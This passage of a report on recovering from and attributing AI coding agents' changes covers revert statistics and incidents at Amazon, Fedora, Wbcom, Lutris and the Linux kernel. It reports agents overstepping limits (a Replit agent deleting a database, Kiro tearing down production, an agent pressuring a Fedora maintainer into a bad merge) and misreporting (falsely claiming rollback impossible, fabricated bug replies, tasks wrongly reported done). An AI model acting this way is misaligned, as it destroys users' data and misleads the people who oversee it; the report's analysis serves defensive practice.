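| Cloud resource | The server that the agent created, or the absence of one it deleted | A separate command, and a snapshot to rebuild a deleted server's data |
| Published package | Copies that users have already installed | A corrected release and a warning to users |
| Leaked secret | The secret in the earlier commit and in every copy of it | A new secret, after revoking the old one |

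A migration, which is a script that changes the structure of a database, can make a revert harmful. Suppose the agent's pull request also included a migration that converted totals from dollars to cents. Reverting the pull request would remove the script from the repository, but the database would still hold cents. The restored code would read a total of 1,250 cents as 1,250 dollars. Rolling back to v41 carries the same risk, so Dana has to check for migrations before doing either.

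Even a reset doesn't help much with leaked secrets. It removes the commit from the branch, but colleagues may have copies and the forge may still store it. Revoking the secret makes it unusable wherever the copies are.

Vanlightly's *Remediation* notes that some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read. If v42 sent customers invoices with wrong totals, the team can only send corrections. Other losses can be recovered only if someone prepared for them. Vanlightly recommends read-only backups, storage that keeps old versions, and logs that record each operation before it happens. These safeguards are most useful outside the agent's control, since an agent with permission to delete the data might otherwise delete the backup too.

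An agent's assessment of what the team can recover is unreliable. Vanlightly mentions a Replit agent that deleted a database and told its user that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked when the user tried it.

### Checkpoints inside the agent

A developer who notices a mistake while still working with the agent may not need git. Claude Code saves the state of files before it edits them, and its `/rewind` command can restore the code, the conversation or both to an earlier prompt. If the developer restores only the code, the conversation still includes the removed edits, so the agent may continue as if they were still in the files.

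Anthropic's documentation describes these checkpoints as a local undo that complements but doesn't replace git. They cover edits that Claude Code makes with its file-editing tools, but not changes it makes through shell commands such as `rm` or `mv`, and normally not edits by Dana or another session. Claude Code deletes the checkpoints along with old sessions. Cursor also keeps its checkpoints on the developer's machine, separate from git, and recommends git for permanent history.

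Excluding shell commands matters because they can do the most damage. Vanlightly describes a case in which Google's Gemini command-line agent failed to create a folder, didn't notice, and lost a user's files by moving them to the nonexistent folder. A checkpoint that saved only edited files would not have restored them, but the user could have recovered them by committing everything before starting the agent, except for any files git had been told to ignore.

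Rewinding to a checkpoint can't undo a commit that the agent has already pushed. It restores the developer's local files, but the commit stays in the remote repository, and the developer has to revert it separately. Checkpoints are therefore most useful in the minutes after an edit, and of little use to a team that discovers the fault after a deployment.

### How often teams undo agent changes

In their 2026 census, Khosravani and Mockus compared how often agent and human commits in the same projects were later reverted:

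| Agent | Agent commits reverted | Human commits reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

They interpret the lower rates for Claude Code and Aider as strong signs of stability, and suggest that OpenHands has a higher rate because developers use it more in new projects, where experimental commits are common.

These rates are weak evidence about harm. If Dana fixes the rounding by hand, commit 137 counts as unreverted, even though it caused customers to receive wrong invoices. A team may also revert a harmless change because it merged too early. Entangled mistakes could lower the rate, because teams avoid reverting a commit that a lot of later work depends on.

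The two groups also did different work. Khosravani and Mockus found words associated with bug fixes in 55.4% of Claude Code's commit messages and 41.8% of human ones, and teams may be less likely to revert a bug fix than an experiment. The human group probably also includes unmarked agent commits. Khosravani and Mockus don't explain how they recognized a revert, so it is hard to judge how many they missed.

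Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured harm more directly, by checking whether a later pull request fixed a problem that a merged one had introduced. They looked for fixes within 30 days that touched at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether each candidate fixed that specific change. In a sample that a person checked, 90% of the fixes the model confirmed did fix the change in question.

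Over the same period in 2025, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The difference is fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain. The study covers popular open-source projects and agents from the first half of 2025, which were much less capable than today's.

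The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they mostly describe different agents. Codex and Devin made most of the pull requests in the follow-up study. Only 63 of Claude Code's pull requests had a full 30 days of data, and two of those needed a fix. Most repairs also don't involve a revert, so a team can fix agents' changes more often than people's and still revert them less often.

Another measure in the census seems to favor agents. Khosravani and Mockus looked at bug fixes by people and checked who had made the previous commit to the same file. Claude Code had made that commit only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. But the measure leaves out bugs that agents fixed themselves, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent made 69.6% of the fixes to agents' pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus consider it their weakest measure of quality,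 partly because their archive lacks many of the later commits.

About half of the follow-up fixes arrived within a week of the merge, so before Dana reverts an agent's pull request from ten days ago, she should check whether someone has already fixed it. If the fix is complete, she can leave both in place. If it isn't, she should revert the fix before the pull request, because it probably changed some of the same lines.

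## Reported clean-ups where attribution was missing, disputed or false

Public accounts of real clean-ups are less complete than the invented example of Dana's rounding error, which includes every detail needed to trace it. Companies rarely publish the commits behind an outage, and maintainers often report a revert without explaining how they found the change. They say least about whether missing attribution slowed anyone down, although preventing such delays is the main practical argument for recording attribution.

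### Amazon's retail outages

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to a Financial Times count cited in Roytburg's (2026) *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. On 2 March, checkout showed customers the wrong delivery times, and Amazon reportedly lost 120,000 orders. On 5 March, customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours, and the reported loss was 6.3 million orders. Both order figures come from Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. At the time, Amazon blamed the 5 March outage on a software deployment.

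On 10 March, Amazon's retail technology teams discussed the incidents at their weekly meeting. The Financial Times had seen a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure spread widely. The trend went back to the third quarter of 2025. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* adds that the note mentioned uses of AI without established safeguards at the time. The Financial Times also saw a later version, from which someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The reports don't include who deleted it or why, so the change could have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

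Amazon said publicly the next day that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let one team's error do more damage than it should have.

Both accounts could be accurate, although they seem to conflict. A change that an engineer types after asking an AI tool for advice is AI-assisted but not AI-written. The original note also covered several months, while Amazon's statement covered about a week. Amazon's claim that the cause was unrelated to AI is harder to accept, since the engineer acted on the tool's advice, although the missing safeguards may well have mattered more.

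Outsiders can't check Amazon's statement that no incident involved AI-written code. A search for commit trailers could disprove it by finding a marked commit, but finding none would prove little, because many agent commits have no mark. Amazon may have used session logs or interviewed the engineers, but it didn't explain in the statement how it reached its conclusion.

None of these reports describes any marks on the faulty changes, how engineers found those changes, or whether they used a rollback or a revert. Nor does any of them link the length of the six-hour outage to missing attribution.

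People can disagree about who was at fault for a change even when they know which agent made it. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) discusses an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro tore down and replaced part of a production system. This took a cost-tracking service offline in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. Quinn, a frequent critic of the company, thinks it was protecting its AI tool at its engineers' expense. A commit trailer naming Kiro would not have settled their disagreement over whether the agent or the people who gave it access were at fault.

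### Why a sign-off rule needs labels

The Financial Times also reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who oversees Amazon's retail technology, had written to staff that senior engineers would now have to approve AI-assisted changes made by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon said in a statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools are false, and it told Rogelberg (2026, *'Proceed with caution'*) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

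Whether or not Amazon planned such a rule, a company that adopted one would need its forge to identify which changes to hold for a senior engineer. If the forge checked only for trailers, it would let unmarked agent commits through. At Bashi AI, only 35% of the pull requests that Manji associated with agents had an explicit mark, so a rule that relied on those marks would have missed the other 65%.

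The rule would also give people a reason to leave the label off. Suppose Dana has an urgent fix and no senior engineer is free until the afternoon. She could avoid waiting for hours by amending the commit to remove the trailer, then merging the fix immediately. Over time, the labels would become less complete, and the team would have fewer labeled commits to search after a failure.

Amazon's wiki incident is an even harder case. If the engineer made the change by hand, no agent edited a file or wrote a commit message, so no tool would have added a trailer. A rule for AI-written code would not have covered the change, and a rule for AI-assisted changes would have identified it only if the engineer had thought to declare asking an AI tool a question, which many people would no more mention than a web search.

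According to Canadian Occupational Safety, Amazon also began a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. Engineers working on them need additional approvals and have to document their changes, which must pass automated reliability checks. These requirements apply whether or not the engineer used AI, so they still cover a change whose trailer is missing, and they are compatible with Amazon's denial. The disadvantage is that they slow down every change to those systems, including the ones people write themselves.

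### An agent behind a Fedora contributor's account

In a May 2026 case, there was little doubt that an agent was involved, but its work appeared under a person's name. Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, noticed that a contributor seemed to be using an agent to resolve bugs, with erratic results. In his first message to Fedora's mailing lists, he complained that the account kept assigning bugs to itself, although its owner apparently didn't maintain the affected packages and so couldn't fix them there.

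Less than an hour and a half later, Williamson posted an update, archived in Fedora (2026). The contributor had told him that someone had compromised his credentials and that he was not behind the agent. This claim rests on the contributor's word, but Williamson decided to treat everything the agent had done with suspicion.

Besides reassigning bugs, the agent posted fabricated replies to bug reports and sent pull requests to several other projects, some of which accepted them, according to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, a news summary reposted by LinuxBot. The most serious change was to Anaconda, Fedora's installer. It's FOSS reports that a maintainer objected to an incorrect fix, but the agent kept replying until the maintainer gave in and merged it.

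The Anaconda team reverted that pull request, but two related ones had already shipped in version 45.5. Tutorial of Life's *An AI agent submitted code to Fedora* (2026), an anonymous blog post, dates version 45.5 to 26 May and version 45.6, which removed the bad code, to 2 June.

Williamson started by going through the account's history in Bugzilla, Fedora's bug tracker, and asked others to look for anything else the contributor's accounts had done. Starting from the account is useful because it works even if the agent didn't label its work. But it also turns up the contributor's own earlier work, so someone has to read each item to tell the two apart. Reverting code was only part of the clean-up, because git can't undo a misleading comment or a wrong assignment in a bug tracker.

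Williamson doesn't say in his update that missing attribution delayed the clean-up. It probably wasn't the main cause of the week between the two Anaconda releases, since he identified the agent the day after the first one. Marking the change as an agent's might have made the Anaconda maintainer more skeptical before the merge. But Fedora's policy on AI-assisted contributions already requires people to be open about using such tools, and an intruder has no reason to comply. Here an agent acted under a person's name, the reverse of the case in which malware committed as "claude".

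Stronger login security might have done more than any commit trailer. In a reply on Fedora's development list, another participant called the case embarrassing if the contributor's explanation was true. As the participant remembered it, two years earlier the project had discussed requiring two-factor login for all contributors, but had only added a weakly worded line to the documentation.

According to Tutorial of Life, the commits and pull requests remain visible, but GitHub now shows the account behind them as "ghost", its placeholder for deleted users. Investigators can therefore no longer list the pull requests by searching for the original username. A project in this position should save a list of the account's activity before anyone deletes the account.

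### An agency that removed accurate trailers

Wbcom Designs, a small agency, maintains more than 100 WordPress plugins and themes. Its staff use Claude Code every day, often with several sessions open at once. *Claude Code Git* (Dubey, 2026) describes six incidents in which an agent did something that git allows but the agency's rules forbid.

The first involved a worktree, an extra working folder that shares a repository's history. An agent building a feature there ran Composer, a tool for the PHP programming language, to regenerate a list of where each piece of the program is stored. Composer wrote the worktree's full path into the list. Dubey then merged the agent's branch and deleted the worktree, so the list pointed to files that no longer existed, and every page of the site returned an error.

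The site was down for about five minutes, until Dubey regenerated the list from the main folder. He calls it a live site in his heading but describes a local development site in the text, so customers were probably unaffected.

Dubey says this was not a git failure. The fault came from a command, which would appear in a session log but not in a commit trailer, so marking the commits would have helped little. Reverting the merge might not have fixed it either, because projects often keep such generated files out of git. The agency now tells its agents not to run that command in a worktree. Dubey also suggests a hook to block it, but he isn't running one himself.

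The second incident was about attribution itself. Dubey doesn't allow AI co-author lines, session identifiers or "Generated with" text in commits or pull requests. In September 2026, the agent broke this standing rule by following an instruction within one session to add trailers. Two commits, one of them in a public repository, went out with a co-author line and a session trailer. The agency rewrote the history and force-pushed it to remove the trailers.

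By Dubey's account, nothing was wrong with the code, so the clean-up took on the usual risks of a force-push just to remove accurate information. Any copy of the old public history has commit hashes that no longer match the agency's, and a deployment record that cites the old hashes would have the same problem. The session trailer was also the more useful of the two lines for finding related faults.

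Dubey doesn't report that missing attribution delayed repairs in either incident. His agency is small enough that someone can probably remember which sessions were running last week. But under the rule, searching its repositories for trailers should return almost nothing, even though agents work in them every day.

The other four incidents concern sessions that share a repository, commits that mix several pieces of work, releases that customers can't yet install, and agents that wrongly report a task as already done. Sharing a repository can also produce false attribution. Suppose one session is fixing invoices while another changes the login page in the same folder. If the first session stages every changed file, its commit will include the login changes, and a session trailer would lead anyone investigating those changes to the wrong log. Dubey's rule against staging everything at once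 prevents this.

### Lutris hides and restores Claude's name

Lutris, a program for managing games on Linux, lost its agent trailers for a different reason. GamingOnLinux's *Lutris now being built with Claude AI* (2026) reports that a user opened a GitHub issue asking "is lutris slop now" and pointing to a growing number of commits that seemed to come from a language model. The project's creator defended the work, citing more than 30 years of programming experience, and said Claude had helped him catch up after a period of illness.

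He then said he had removed Claude's co-author credit from the commits a few days earlier because he suspected the issue might come up. He added, "So good luck figuring out what's generated and what is not." The complaints that followed focused largely on the concealment, and he had restored the attribution by 13 March 2026.

GamingOnLinux doesn't explain how he removed or restored the credit. If he only changed a setting, any agent commits he made while the credit was off may still have no trailer, and a search of the history for Claude's name would miss them.

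The report mentions no faulty release and no change the project had to revert, so missing attribution didn't delay a recovery here. It did affect users, some of whom commented that they had uninstalled Lutris or would switch to another program. Other commenters didn't mind an experienced developer using AI but objected to hiding it. One maintainer had been able to remove a record that many people wanted, and the project depended on the same person to restore it.

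### A kernel patch whose reviewer was not told

A missing label can also matter before anything goes wrong. At a conference in June 2025, the Linux kernel developer Sasha Levin presented a patch credited to him in version 6.15 of the kernel. A language model had written all of it, including the commit message, and Levin had reviewed and tested it. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reported the talk on LWN, a Linux news site. The maintainer who had accepted the patch learned from the article that a model had written it.

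The patch replaced a custom lookup table in the kernel's tracing code with the kernel's standard version, which Levin had written. It also dropped `__read_mostly`, a hint about where to keep data that programs often read but seldom change. The commit message didn't mention this. The maintainer missed the removal, and Levin acknowledged that he had missed it too. A reader noticed it on the day the article appeared.

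In the comments, the maintainer said the patch had looked like an analysis tool's output and that he had thought of asking. He overlooked the missing hint because he believed Levin had written the patch, and Levin would not have removed the hint without saying so. If he had known a model wrote it, he would have examined it more carefully, and he thinks he would have caught the mistake.

The maintainer's explanation is specific enough to be plausible, though hindsight may have made him more confident. Reviewers can't check every line with equal care, so they rely partly on what they know about the author. The maintainer saw Levin's name and expected the commit message to mention a change like this, so he overlooked one that it left out. One reader disagreed that this justified a label, arguing that whoever submits a patch is responsible for it, whatever tool they used, and that only its correctness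 matters.

The omission itself was minor. Another reader thought it would make little difference to performance and might even be an improvement, and the maintainer later called it a red herring because the real issue was transparency. The reader who found it proposed a small follow-up patch to restore the hint. Neither Levin nor the maintainer mentions a failure in use that the missing label could have prolonged. In the maintainer's view, the patch would have received a more careful review if it had been labelled.

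According to LWN, the disclosure surprised other developers too and arguably started the kernel community's current debate about AI tools. Another developer, David Alan Gilbert, then proposed requirements for disclosing their use. Contributors can now record this information in the kernel's Assisted-by trailer, but maintainers still rely on them to add it.

### Removing everything by one author

If every agent commit had an accurate label, a team could list them all, but removing them all would be harder than it sounds, as two cases involving people show. A reader's comment under Corbet's article mentions both cases to argue that the source of a patch matters as well as its content.

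In 2021, the Linux project banned new patches from the University of Minnesota after researchers there had sent it deliberately flawed ones as an experiment. The kernel already contained many patches from people at the university. Maintainers set out to revert them, then reviewed them individually and found that most were sound. Reverting them all would have brought back bugs that the sound patches had fixed.

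A search for the university's address would have returned years of honest work and missed the flawed patches that caused the ban, because the researchers had sent those from ordinary email accounts under invented names. After an attack, a search for "Claude" could likewise return honest work and miss the attacker's commits if they carry a developer's name.

In the other case, the changes consistently appeared under one name. In 2024, developers discovered a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool. A maintainer known as Jia Tan had put it there after earning trust with many useful patches. Anyone could list the commits under that name, but someone still had to read them to separate the useful ones from those that prepared the attack, which their author had tried to make look harmless.

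The script that activated the xz backdoor was only in the release archives, not in the git repository. Release archives are the packaged copies of the source code that Linux distributions download and build. Reverting every commit by Jia Tan would have left the script in the archives and the backdoor on any computer that had already installed it. Distributions moved their users back to older versions, while developers examined the rest of Jia Tan's work.
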